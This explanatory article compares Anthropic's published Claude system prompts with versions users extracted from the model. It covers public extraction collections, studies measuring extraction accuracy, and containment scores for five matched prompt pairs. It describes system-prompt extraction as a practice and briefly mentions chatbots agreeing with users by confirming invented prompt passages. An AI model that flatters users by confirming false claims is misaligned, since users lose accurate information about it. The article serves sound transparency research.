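# Comparing Anthropic's published Claude system prompts with extracted versions

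## What Anthropic publishes and what Claude actually receives

Claude is a family of large language models made by the AI company Anthropic. Most people use it as a chatbot, on the website claude.ai or in an app. When someone types a question there, the app puts a system prompt in front of it, a long text from Anthropic with instructions on who Claude is, how it should talk and what it should refuse. Developers place system prompts before a conversation, and users normally do not see them. Since August 2024, Anthropic has posted system prompts for its consumer apps in its release notes. Users have also got Claude to repeat its instructions and have posted the results online. People often call these texts leaked prompts, but "extracted" is more accurate because they come from the model, not an insider.

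Comparisons fairly consistently show that the published prompt is real and that most of its wording appears in the extracted version. They also show that it is only a small part of what the app sends to Claude. Most of the rest covers tools, such as web search, and optional features, such as memory. Readers of Anthropic's release notes can therefore learn how Claude is supposed to handle a political argument or a question about self-harm, but they will learn very little about how it is supposed to search the web.

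### How the app builds the context

A language model keeps no memory of a chat between replies, so for each reply the app sends it the whole conversation so far as one text, called the context, and the model computes a continuation. The context begins with the system prompt, which the app assembles from several layers.

The general layer is the core prompt, which is roughly what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) is the Korean edition of the page for a model released on 1 September 2026, but the prompt itself is in English. The prompt covers Anthropic's products, refusals, legal and financial questions, tone and formatting, the user's mental health, political even-handedness, Claude's own mistakes, and the model's knowledge cutoff date.

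Claude also receives tool definitions. A tool is a program outside the model, such as a search engine or a weather service. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a request in a set format, and the app carries out the request and adds the result to the context. A tool's definition is a formal description of its name and the inputs it takes, and the model needs it in the context to write a request. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison has followed Claude's prompts closely. In *system-prompts*, his collection of posts about them, Willison (2026) reported that he asked the Claude app for a list of its tools in April 2026 and got 23 names. The list included tools for searching the web, running commands, looking through the user's past chats, fetching sports results, and displaying maps and recipes. None of these definitions is in Anthropic's release notes.

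Tool definitions specify the form of a request, while tool instructions are ordinary prose on when Claude should use a tool and what it may do with the result, including what it may output. Much like the core prompt, these instructions are rules for Claude's behavior, and users have good reason to want to read them.

The published prompts sometimes depend on these missing layers. Willison quotes a passage from the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 that requires Claude to call a tool named tool_search before concluding that it lacks a capability. The app withholds some tools until such a search finds them, and Anthropic does not publish the list of these tools.

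Feature blocks are passages that the app adds only when a feature is on. The Fable 5.1 prompt lists the features users can switch on and off: web search, deep research, code execution and file creation, artifacts (documents and small programs that open beside the chat), reference to past chats, and memory. Users can also write preferences about tone or formatting and choose a writing style.

The user's message comes last, and Anthropic may add text to it before Claude receives it. Anthropic discloses in the same prompt that it may send Claude reminders or warnings when a classifier (a program that screens the conversation) fires or some other condition is met. It names six of these, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a reminder for long conversations, the last of which it appends to the user's message. The page briefly describes their purpose but doesn't include their wording.

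Some of this picture rests on Claude's own output. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) described asking Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending abusive conversations, which no longer appeared in the published prompt. According to the model's reply, the core prompt is followed by blocks for particular features and tools, which the app adds depending on what is enabled in the session. The reply listed rules for ending conversations, notes on memory, tools for past chats, guidelines for search and citation, and instructions for making files. A model's description of its own context is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits the list of features that Anthropic publishes and the general shape of the extracted prompts. The order of the layers is less certain. In a pair of extracted prompts that a user posted on Diffchecker as *claude-opus-4.8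 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, a rule about voice notes comes before the core section, and one of the two prompts also has a token budget (a limit on the amount of text) there.

Two people who open the same model at the same time can therefore have quite different contexts before their first message. It is fair to say in Anthropic's defence that there is no single Claude system prompt to publish, but that does not explain why Anthropic leaves the standard text for web search out of the archive.

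### What Anthropic undertook in August 2024

In March 2024, before Anthropic had a policy of publishing its system prompts, Amanda Askell, a researcher at the company, publicly explained one for the then new Claude 3 in detail. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, treated the archive that followed in August as an extension of that disclosure.

Alex Albert, whom ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* identified as Anthropic's head of developer relations, made the announcement on X on 26 August 2024. He wrote in the post, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* reproduced in full, that the documentation had a new section of release notes and that Anthropic would "log changes we make to the default system prompts on Claude dot ai" and in its mobile apps. He added that the system prompt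 does not affect the API, the interface through which developers send text to the model from their own software.

That wording limits the promise. It covers only the website and mobile apps, and only their *default* prompts, which may exclude text the app adds when a user turns on a feature. It commits Anthropic to logging changes but sets no deadline. Albert did not say whether it covers tools. SiliconANGLE nevertheless reported that Anthropic had revealed its "entire corpus" of system prompts for its most popular models, which is more than Albert had claimed. Much of the later surprise at extracted prompts comes from reading the promise that broadly.

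The published prompts don't cover the API because developers who build on it write their own system prompt or use none. In May 2025, Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was. It replied vaguely that it was an AI assistant made by Anthropic, with none of the product details that the published prompt supplies. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did over the API with no system prompt, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. The published text therefore applies to one way of using Claude, and a company's customer-service bot built on the same model may behave differently.

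The first batch covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (SiliconANGLE lists a "Claude 3.5 Opus", which is on neither Willison's list nor Anthropic's page.) All three prompts were dated 12 July 2024, about six weeks before Albert's post. They were short by later standards and read like character notes. Claude was to respond as if "completely face blind" when shown a photograph of a person, and to avoid opening a reply with "Certainly".

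### The archive as it stands

For two years Anthropic kept every prompt on one page, and an early version of its *System prompts* marked the changes between versions in bold. By 2 September 2026 it had split the page into an index and a separate page for each model, which can hold several dated entries. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and a revision of 18 January 2026. In *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the Future of Life Institute counted three entries each for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in November 2025, and one each for Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

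Adding ".md" to the address of any page returns the same content as Markdown, a plain-text format with light markup. This makes the prompts easier to check, because software can compare two plain-text files word by word and list every difference.

The texts in the archive are templates, with the placeholder {{currentDateTime}} where the app would insert the date and time of the chat. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024), the German edition of one of the three original pages, has the placeholder in its second and third sentences. The Fable 5.1 prompt has it once, a few lines from the end. Willison suggests that it is there because of caching, since a provider can reuse its computation on opening text that stays the same from chat to chat, and a date near the top would interfere with that. Because of the placeholder, even a perfect extraction will differ from the published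 text in at least one place.

Anthropic has changed its account of what the archive contains. Its *Release Notes* overview referred to the "latest default system prompts" in the web and mobile applications. In a copy of *System prompts* from 27 October 2026, the index page refers to "core system prompts" and does not mention that a model might have more than one. A copy from 29 November 2026 has a new paragraph in which Anthropic explains that, for current models, the pages give "one version of the core system prompt", which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including those with search on, use other versions, which Anthropic does not publish.

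Before that admission, a reader could suppose that the core prompt was the same for everyone and that only the tool material was missing. The Fable 5.1 prompt already contained a clue that this was wrong. It has Claude suggest "enabling web search" when it is unsure of something recent, which is an odd instruction for a chat where search is already on. One extracted prompt on Diffchecker has the opposite rule in a block labelled search_first, where Claude has the search tool and must use it before answering any factual question about the present-day world. Nobody has verified that text, but it is the sort of rule an unpublished prompt for chats with search on would contain.

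Anthropic has published more than one version of the prompt for a single model before. In *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, Copes noticed that the November 2024 entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has two similar sets of instructions, one for text chats and one for chats with images. Anthropic can evidently publish variants, so its current practice of publishing only one is a choice.

Anthropic has still not published the tool instructions. Willison (2026) complained in April that the published prompts omit the tool descriptions, and in September he was still finding unpublished parts of the instructions. The new paragraph on the index page concerns versions of the core prompt and does not mention tool instructions or definitions. Nothing else on the page indicates that Anthropic has begun to publish either.

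As of September 2026, the archive also had no prompts for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, or Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, as Willison pointed out with some regret. These are the products in which Claude works on a user's files for long stretches. Piebald (2026), an outside software team, keeps a public list of Claude Code's prompts and updates it with each release. In June 2026 the list grew from 350 prompts to 515, and its change log covered 216 versions of the program.

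Few competitors publish even this much. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey found no disclosure of system prompts for frontier systems at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The exception was xAI, which posts its Grok chatbot's prompts on GitHub. Willison overlooked this in April 2026 when he said Anthropic was the only major laboratory to publish such prompts.

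### Accurate, complete, current

People who compare a published prompt with an extracted one tend to ask whether Anthropic is being honest. That combines three questions with different answers.

One question is whether the published text is accurate, meaning that its sentences appear word for word in what the model receives. To check this, one looks for each published passage in the extracted prompt. The new paragraph on the index page makes a missing passage much weaker evidence of inaccuracy, because the chat may have run on one of the unpublished versions. Turning search off does not rule this out, since Anthropic says only that its published text is used in "some" chats with search off. A close match is still good evidence that the text is accurate.

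Completeness depends on how much of the extracted prompt is missing from the published one. Every word of a published prompt can be accurate even if the prompt omits much of what the model received. Someone who has turned on memory, file creation and search will find more unpublished text than someone who has turned everything off, so a completeness figure means little unless the settings are reported with it.

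The published text may not be current, because an entry's date marks the start of a version and doesn't guarantee that Anthropic has changed nothing since. Checking this requires extractions from several dates. For example, the Fable 5.1 prompt lists Claude Sonnet 5 among Anthropic's most recent models, but Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September 2026, four weeks after the entry's date (Willison, 2026). An extraction made after that release would help show whether Fable 5.1 still had the outdated list or Anthropic had revised the prompt. Under Albert's commitment, a revision should appear in the archive with its own date.

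## Checking that an extracted prompt is genuine

When a model repeats its instructions to a user, it generates that reply like any other. It may copy its context word for word, but it may also skip passages, paraphrase them or make them up. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) point out in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that language models can write plausible prompts about as well as people can, so a convincing style doesn't show that an extracted prompt is genuine.

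Anyone can check the core of an extracted Claude prompt against Anthropic's published text. The unpublished part is longer and more interesting, but outsiders can check it only indirectly.

### The public collections

Most people find extracted prompts in public collections on GitHub. The pseudonymous collector Pliny (2025) runs one of the best-known, *CL4R1T4S*, and asks readers to send in anything they have leaked, extracted or reverse-engineered. Pliny asks contributors to include the model's name and version, and the date of extraction "if known". Someone who extracted a prompt themselves would normally know the date, so Pliny apparently also accepts texts that contributors found elsewhere.

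Ásgeir Thor Johnson runs another large collection, system_prompts_leaks. According to the guide *How to read system_prompts_leaks* (2026), it covers Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as well as coding tools such as Cursor and Copilot.

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 AI products. They took the texts from six such collections and asked the maintainers how they worked. The maintainers said they check texts by hand. They repeat an extraction in separate chat sessions to see whether the same text comes back, and they judge whether it is consistent with itself and plausible for the product.

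Recording the text faithfully is a separate problem. After Johnson got Claude to write out a prompt of more than 16,000 words, he posted it in several files, some of which he had tidied up for human readers. He described one as the closest to the original, but even that file begins with his own comment about how he obtained the text. Someone who compares an edited file with Anthropic's page will count Johnson's changes as differences between the two prompts. Copying can also change the text. For example, a chat window displays Markdown marks as headings and bullets, and a user who copies the reply may lose the marks.

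### Repeating the extraction

The maintainers' main check is sensible because a model that invents its instructions will usually invent different ones the next time, while text that is really in the context stays the same.

Agreement between several extractions of the same prompt is decent evidence that they are accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 11 models, using prompts they already knew. They trained a separate model to estimate how much of the real prompt each extraction contained, based on how well the extractions agreed. Its high-confidence predictions that an extraction had succeeded were right more than 90% of the time for every model in the main results except Alpaca-7B, a small model, for which they were right 80% of the time.

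Zhang and colleagues' test was much easier than the Claude case, though. From one of their three sources, they excluded prompts over 256 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, counted 6,471 tokens in the search instructions alone of an extracted Claude prompt. The test's standard was also fairly loose. An extraction passed if it contained 90% of the real prompt's tokens in the right order, but the missing tenth of a very long prompt can hold whole sets of rules. On average, 86% of the extractions from GPT-4 met that standard, but only 63% contained every sentence exactly. Some of the inexact extractions had only trivial errors, such as a changed capital letter.

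Repetition also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of extraction from 41 commercial models, found that 11 named the wrong developer when describing themselves, including five that claimed to come from OpenAI. When the team approached the 11 models in several different ways, six never gave the right answer, so repeating the question to one of those six would have produced a stable but false answer.

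Repeated extractions are even more likely to match when the text is vague. Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts were similar enough in meaning, and all 41 models passed. Yet only one of the results, from xAI's Grok, reproduced the wording of a prompt. The researchers classed 68% as weak, containing little beyond the model's basic identity and general guidelines on being helpful and avoiding harm. Most chatbots will describe themselves in those terms whether or not a system prompt tells them to.

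In tests where they knew the true prompt, Zheng and colleagues found that more consistent extractions were also more accurate. They acknowledge that without the original, their score measures agreement between attempts, not accuracy. For Claude, the value of that agreement depends on what text is repeated. If several hundred words of odd, specific instructions come back identically in separate chats, the model is almost certainly reading them from its context. A recurring statement that Claude values honesty is almost no evidence that an extracted prompt is genuine.

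Two extractions can differ even when both are genuine, because Claude's instructions vary with the chat and the user's settings. Discarding every text that appears only once may therefore lose real variants, and merging differing texts may produce a prompt that no user received.

### Comparing collections

If two people extract a prompt separately and get the same text, neither is likely to have forged it. Lin and colleagues applied this check to their whole sample. For each of the 88 prompts, they searched the other five collections for a text from the same product and measured the overlap with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

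overlap = 2 × matching characters ÷ (length of one text + length of the other)

The score is 100% when two texts are identical and 0% when they have nothing in common. If a product had several matches, Lin and colleagues kept the highest.

| Result of the search | Prompts (of 88) |
|---|---|
| No text for the same product in another collection | 38 |
| At least one such text | 50 |
| Best overlap above 70% | 22 |
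| Best overlap above 90% | 12 |
| Best overlap of 99% or more | 8 |

Each of the last three rows is part of the row above it. Only a quarter of the prompts have a counterpart with more than 70% overlap. For the 38 without a match, the only evidence that they are genuine is what the maintainers say about their own checks. Lin and colleagues write in their limitations section that they "confirmed high overlap", which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

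Lin and colleagues are right that a low score doesn't make a prompt a fake. The coefficient penalises differences in length. Their text for Claude Opus 4.6 has 102,000 characters, while another collection's has 237,000 because it includes the full tool definitions. Even if every character of the shorter text appeared in the longer one, the score could not exceed 2 × 102 ÷ (102 + 237), or about 60%, so the two texts would miss the 70% mark even if both were flawless extractions. The extraction date also affects the score. The best match for GPT-5 scored only 26.1%, which they attribute to an extraction on a different date with different tools. In a few cases the closest match was a different generation of the product, as when they compared Grok-1 with Grok-2.

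High scores, by contrast, can overstate the evidence that a prompt is genuine. Lin and colleagues call the six collections independent, which is true in that different people maintain them, but they report no test of whether one collection copied from another. All six are public, so copying files between them is easy. Two people who extracted a long prompt separately would probably get slightly different text, with differences in the date, the line breaks or the enabled tools. An overlap of 99% could mean that both extractions were excellent, but it could equally mean that both files came from a single extraction.

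If two extracted files have the same typing error or stop at the same odd point, one probably derives from the other. Each file's GitHub history would also show which came first. Without these checks, two matching collections could be counted as independent evidence when both may come from a single extraction.

The website LeakHub treats agreement as proof, marking a prompt as "verified" once at least two users have submitted texts that are 85% similar or more. The first submitter then gets 100 points and each user who confirms the text gets 50, even if they both copied it from CL4R1T4S. The threshold also allows large differences between long prompts. Fifteen percent of a 102,000-character text is about 15,000 characters, while the average system prompt from 2024 in Lin and colleagues' sample had 9,000. LeakHub's database records whether a product requires a login or a paid account and whether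 the text includes tool prompts, but it has no field for the date of the extraction, which a reader would need in order to compare the text with one of Anthropic's dated entries.

### Comparing with a known original

Comparing an extracted prompt with the original is a better check than comparing it with other extractions, but few originals have been available for Claude. An early one was the Claude 3 prompt that Amanda Askell explained in March 2024. In a later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues compared her text with one they had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet about nine days after the date in hers. The two were very similar, with small differences in wording, but the extraction consistently lacked three sentences on how Claude should deal with stereotypes, controversial topics and widely held views it disagrees with. It also had an extra sentence about Claude being unable to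 open links or videos.

Zhang and colleagues got the same text on every attempt, so they thought it plausible that the extraction was right and that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. That is a reasonable guess. If the model always skipped the same passage, that would explain the gap but not the new sentence, which reads like part of a real prompt. Nobody can confirm the guess from Anthropic's archive, because its earliest entries date from July 2024. So even with an original, an unexplained difference may be an extraction error or a revision by the developer, and telling which requires an original from the same day as the extraction.

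Many extracted Claude Code prompts can be checked against the software package, which users install on their own computers and where outsiders can read the originals. Zheng and colleagues did this for the prompt of one subagent (a helper that Claude Code starts for a particular job). Their extraction was worded differently from the original but had a semantic similarity of 0.94, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. An extraction like this is good enough for learning what the subagent may and may not do, but not for quoting Anthropic or comparing two versions word by word.

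The same team later claimed a better result in *System Prompt Open*, a gallery of its extractions (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026, the team announced that its extractions from Claude Code matched leaked source code with 85–95% accuracy. The gallery doesn't explain how the team measured accuracy, so the figure could refer to wording, meaning or the number of rules recovered. Anthropic also changes Claude Code's prompts often, so a fair comparison would need an extraction and source code from the same release. Most importantly, Claude Code is a different product from the consumer app. The results make it more believable that Claude can report its instructions accurately, but they don't authenticate any particular text extracted from the app.

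For the app, the published prompt is the only original available, and the amount of it that appears verbatim in an extracted version is a useful measure of how well the model copied. But a close match doesn't show that the unpublished part is genuine, because anyone could paste Anthropic's published text at the top of a fake and add invented tool instructions underneath.

### Testing the model's behavior

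A system prompt should change how the model behaves, so one way to test a prompt is to look for that change. Willison tried this with the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. Its published text includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises the character as Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the same request, the reply began with the example's first sentence word for word and offered a skateboarding axolotl with the same comet tail and grin.

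A model is very unlikely to choose an axolotl by chance, so the example was probably in the context. Anthropic could conceivably have used such examples in training, though, in which case the axolotl would also have appeared without a system prompt. Sending the same request through the API without one would have been a useful check, but Willison doesn't report trying it.

His test confirmed a passage that was already public, but the method should also work on unpublished text if the passage is strange enough. One example in the extracted Claude 4 prompt would make a poor test. In it, a parent wants the first verse of "Let It Go" in a decorated document for a daughter's birthday, and Claude offers an original ice princess poem instead. A model that had never received the example might well offer the same thing, because such a poem is the obvious substitute.

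Ordinary behavior is weak evidence for or against an instruction, as Willison's letter-counting tests show. The published prompt for Claude 3.7 told the model to count letters one by one, because it had trouble with questions such as how many Rs are in "strawberry". Anthropic dropped that instruction for Claude 4. Willison asked Sonnet 4 the question both in the app and through the API, and it answered correctly each time, so a correct count doesn't show that the prompt contains the instruction.

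In the other experiment, an instruction had no visible effect even though it was certainly in the context. The Claude 3.7 prompt had an instruction to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before answering, in case the puzzle had been modified. Willison gave Sonnet 4 a riddle which states that a surgeon is the boy's father, and the model replied that the boy must have two fathers. He then added the old instruction to the system prompt, and the model still couldn't solve the riddle without a lot of extra prodding. A failed behavioral test therefore can't show that an extracted rule is false.

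Checking a prompt against facts about the product can mislead in a similar way. The extracted Claude 4 prompt lists the programming libraries available in artifacts and states that no others will work. Willison knew this was wrong because he had run artifacts that used Pyodide, which runs Python in a web browser, and had seen it on the artifact page's list of permitted outside code. A genuine prompt can contain such an error, since Anthropic's staff can make mistakes in a prompt or forget to update it, and a faithful extraction will reproduce their mistakes. This somewhat weakens the maintainers' plausibility check. A collector who corrected the list, or rejected the text because of it, would be removing something that Claude may really have received.

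### Extractions made through the API

Many extractions come from the API, including those that Zheng and colleagues made from 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the APIs of many companies. The consumer app's prompt does not apply to the API, which is why Willison got a vague answer when he asked Claude Opus 4 there which model it was.

Someone who asks Claude for its instructions through the API may be asking for a text that doesn't exist. The model can still give a believable description, because it learned in training what system prompts look like and how Claude usually behaves. If a developer has supplied a system prompt, the model may repeat it accurately, but that text is the developer's, not Anthropic's.

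A model may receive hidden instructions through an API even when the developer supplies no system prompt. Willison noted that GPT-5 seemed to have a hidden prompt like this in OpenAI's API, though this is not evidence that Anthropic does the same. If an API extraction did reveal real hidden instructions, they would be the API's instructions and not necessarily the app's. A collection entry labelled only "Claude Opus 4.5" could come from the app, the API or Claude Code, and a reader who can't find out which has nothing to compare it with.

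### Claude's own account of its context

Some people check an extracted prompt by asking the model about it. One person who posts extracted prompts advised a doubtful reader to ask the model whether certain parts were correct, and then to ask about passages that were not in the claimed prompt. The second step is the valuable one, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its user will confirm both genuine and invented passages, and only the invented ones reveal this tendency. Asking about a passage also puts it into the conversation, so the model can then discuss it fluently whether or not it was in the system prompt.

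Claude's denials aren't much better as evidence. Under the styles section of the extracted Claude 4 prompt, Claude should not mention that section's instructions to the user unless they are directly relevant. If that text is genuine, Claude may deny having the instructions because it is following this rule too strictly.

In 2025 Willison called asking models about themselves "mostly a bad idea", and later that year he complained again about how badly these tools answer such questions. The usual objection is that a model's training data predates the product built around it. That objection is weaker for the system prompt, because the prompt is in Claude's context and Claude can repeat it without having learned it in training.

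If the model quotes a long, specific passage, other people can look for the same words in their own chats. A summary is harder to check, since the model may be mixing what is in its context with what it has learned about chatbots. Its explanations of why Anthropic wrote a rule, or of how the app puts the prompt together, deserve the least trust, because the context may not contain that information. When Willison asked about the tool for ending conversations, Claude gave both rules that could have come from the context and a theory about layers that it may have worked out itself.

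### How much evidence is enough

These checks can be ranked by how much they justify, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. A single text without a date, a model version or a named product is only a lead. It may suggest what to look for in a better extraction.
2. The same specific wording has come back in several new chats, and the collector has recorded the date, the product and the enabled features. The text then very probably reflects something in Claude's context, although the model may have left parts out each time.
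3. A second person has extracted the same wording under similar settings without having seen the first text. This makes forgery unlikely as well as invention. The second person's independence has to be shown, for instance by dated chat records, and two matching files on GitHub don't show it.
4. A peculiar passage has a peculiar effect in the app, and the effect disappears through the API. This is strong evidence for that passage, but it doesn't carry over to the rest of the text.
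5. The extraction matches an original of the same version that Anthropic published or shipped. Only this justifies treating the matching words as exactly Anthropic's. No such original is public for the app's tool instructions.

According to the maintainers, a good text in one of the collections meets the main condition of the second level, though often without a full record of the settings. Such a text is enough to show that Claude probably has a certain rule about searching the web, especially if the rule is long and oddly specific. It can't support an argument that depends on a single word, and it is even weaker evidence that a rule is missing, because a model can skip a paragraph without leaving a visible gap.

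## Matching the two texts and measuring the difference

If an extraction that has passed those checks is missing a quarter of the published wording, Anthropic may have posted text that it doesn't use, or the extraction may come from the wrong model, the wrong month or a chat with different settings. A comparison therefore needs a matched pair, meaning a published and an extracted prompt for the same model, date and settings.

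### Choosing a matched pair

A file's label is weak evidence of which model it came from. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) warn in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, a study of 407 system prompts, that Anthropic's prompts for an Opus and a Sonnet model from the same day can share 97% of their five-word sequences. A text from one model would therefore closely match the other's prompt. The knowledge cutoff can help to tell them apart. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Willison (2026) gave a reliable cutoff of August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6 and May 2025 for Opus 4.6, which had come out twelve days earlier.

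The date matters because Anthropic revises prompts without renaming the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, split the archive into separate files for each model and revision and dated every change, so readers can find the entry that was current on a given day. This works only for changes Anthropic has logged. There may be unlogged changes, since O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* describes an extracted prompt as full of hotfixes, or small repairs for particular faults.

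Outside events sometimes narrow down when a prompt was extracted. Anthropic says in a passage of the Claude Opus 5 prompt, quoted by Willison (2026), that it suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. A Fable 5 text in a public collection by 11 July must therefore have been extracted either in the first days after the model's release or between 1 and 11 July.

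Both texts also have to come from the consumer app. The corpus that Patsakis and colleagues studied includes a 34,900-word prompt for Claude Cowork. Anthropic's archive doesn't cover Cowork, so comparing that prompt with a published Claude prompt would make a large amount of text look hidden.

Features are harder to match because Anthropic hasn't always published the text for the same settings. In October 2025, Anthropic's published prompt for Haiku 4.5 had Claude tell people they could turn on web search for recent news, while the one for Sonnet 4.5, on the same page, had Claude search without asking permission. The first seems to be for chats with search off and the second for chats with search on. The text Anthropic publishes for current models comes from chats with search off, so that is the setting to use for a new extraction.

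Even two people who have never changed their settings can receive different feature blocks, because the defaults vary by plan. According to the release notes Anthropic posted for its apps in August 2026, memory is on by default for personal accounts (Free, Pro and Max) and off for Team and Enterprise accounts. A collector should therefore record the plan along with the date.

The date placeholder is a minor problem because replacing both it and the real date with the same dummy word before the comparison removes the difference.

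Tool definitions matter far more. Patsakis and colleagues counted 2,819 words in the published prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, or about 17,000 characters at six characters per word. That is about 17% of the 102,000-character file that Lin and colleagues used for the model, but only about 7% of the 237,000-character file with full tool definitions. Either percentage could be correct, depending on the file, so any figure for completeness needs a note on whether it includes tool definitions.

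Even one collection can contain several candidate files for the same model, so a comparison should name the file it used. The unsigned guide *Archived Prompts*, for example, lists three files for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### What containment measures

Patsakis and colleagues measure how much of the published prompt survives in the extraction with a quantity called containment:

containment = five-word sequences of the published prompt that also occur in the extracted prompt ÷ all five-word sequences of the published prompt

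The sequences overlap. The first covers words 1 to 5, the second covers words 2 to 6, and so on. A text of *n* words therefore has *n* − 4 sequences. Five words is a compromise, because shorter sequences, such as "if the person asks", turn up by chance in many prompts, while longer ones make the score more sensitive to trivial edits.

The Sonnet 4.5 prompt has a sentence that begins "Claude never curses unless the person asks for it or curses themselves". Those 12 words contain 8 sequences. Suppose that the extraction has "user" instead of "person", the sixth word:

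| Sequence in the published text | Still in the extraction? |
|---|---|
| Claude never curses unless the | yes |
| never curses unless the person | no |
| curses unless the person asks | no |
| unless the person asks for | no |
| the person asks for it | no |
| person asks for it or | no |
| asks for it or curses | yes |
| for it or curses themselves | yes |

Three of the eight five-word sequences still match, so containment is 37.5%, although 11 of the 12 words are the same and the rule hasn't changed. A word in the middle of a text belongs to five sequences, so changing it stops all five from matching. If only the first word had changed, seven sequences would still match and containment would be 87.5%.

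Very different changes can therefore produce the same low score. In the study, the containment for Opus 4.7 was 76%. A single changed word breaks five sequences, so scattered changes to one word in 21 are enough to lose 24% of them. The same score could also mean that one block of about a quarter of the text is missing. The published Opus 4.7 prompt has 3,678 words, so 76% could reflect about 176 small rewordings or a gap of almost 900 words. The rewordings might come from a slightly careless copy of the right prompt, while the gap could include every rule on a subject. Only a word-by-word comparison can distinguish the two.

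Two texts can also score high despite an important difference in meaning. Deleting the word "not" from one rule in the Fable 5 prompt would reverse the rule but lower containment by only about 0.2 percentage points. A score above 90% is good evidence that the two texts are versions of the same document, but it doesn't confirm the wording of any given sentence.

Adding tool definitions to the extracted file changes the length ratio a great deal but barely affects containment. This is a big advantage over the symmetrical measures that researchers often use to compare documents, such as Jaccard similarity, which Patsakis and colleagues also use. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct sequences that two texts share by the number that appear in either. When a 3,000-word prompt sits unchanged inside a 20,000-word one, their Jaccard similarity is only about 15%, while the shorter prompt's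 containment is 100%.

Other pairs in the study help show what counts as low. RooCode is a coding assistant that began as a modified copy of another, Cline, and 54% of the sequences in its prompt also appear in Cline's. The highest containment between the prompts for Claude Code and xAI's Grok, which come from rival companies, is 18%. Two texts that are supposed to be the same prompt should score well above both figures.

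Some differences come from the files rather than the prompts. In a copy of Anthropic's page from October 2025, paragraphs run together without a space, as in "created by Anthropic.The current date is". A program that splits text at spaces would treat "Anthropic.The" as one word and lose about five matching sequences there. With 60 such joins, a 3,000-word prompt would lose about 10% of its containment even if the wording were identical. Patsakis and colleagues don't describe how they cleaned the texts, so small gaps between their scores are weak evidence that the prompts differ.

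### The five matched pairs

Patsakis and colleagues collected their 407 files from four public collections, including CL4R1T4S and system_prompts_leaks, between 17 June and 11 July 2026. The files cover 62 companies. The largest categories are chat assistants (155 prompts), coding agents (108) and narrow or embedded assistants (99). The researchers grouped files from the same company as duplicates if their Jaccard similarity was at least 85%, unless the file names indicated different models. This gave 29 groups covering 66 files and left 370 distinct documents.

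All but 31 of the files are extracted or reconstructed. Those 31 are copies of Anthropic's own published prompts, which system_prompts_leaks also archives. They gave the researchers five models with both a published and an extracted text:

| Model | Containment | Published words | Extracted words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 94% | 3,344 | 24,784 | 7.4 |
| Fable 5 | 88% | 2,677 | 17,501 | 6.5 |
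| Opus 4.6 | 86% | 2,819 | 14,190 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 76% | 3,678 | 21,177 | 5.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 2,882 | 23,425 | 8.1 |
| Mean | 76% | 3,080 | 20,215 | 6.6 |

The extracted texts are five to eight times as long as the published ones. In four of the five pairs, most of the published wording appears verbatim in the extraction. Patsakis and colleagues say they flag Sonnet 4.6 instead of including it in the aggregate, but their 76% mean includes it. Without Sonnet 4.6, the mean is 86%.

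Anthropic later said that it uses unpublished versions of the core prompt. The four extractions with higher scores are so long that they probably come from chats with several tools on, likely including search, and so from these unpublished versions. If so, the scores indicate that the unpublished versions share most of their wording with the published one, at least for these four models.

Patsakis and colleagues then compared the kinds of text in the prompts. They split each prompt into blocks of about a paragraph and used a program to categorize each block by its words. On average, the program classed 34.5% of the published text as safety policy and 17.1% as text about tools and protocols. In the extracted prompts, the averages were 8.9% for safety and 57.2% for tools.

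It would be easy to conclude that the published prompts exaggerate how much Anthropic tells Claude about safety. The shares alone can't show that, because the extracted prompts are so much longer. Multiplying each share by the average length gives approximate amounts:

| Category | Published share | Extracted share | Published words | Extracted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% | about 1,060 | about 1,800 |
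| Tools and protocols | 17.1% | 57.2% | about 530 | about 11,560 |
| Everything else | 48.4% | 33.9% | about 1,490 | about 6,850 |

By this estimate, Claude receives about 740 more words on safety than Anthropic publishes. Safety still makes up a smaller share of the text Claude receives, because that text also includes some 11,000 words about tools. The figures are rough because the paper gives only average shares for the five pairs, and multiplying an average share by an average length doesn't generally give the average word count.

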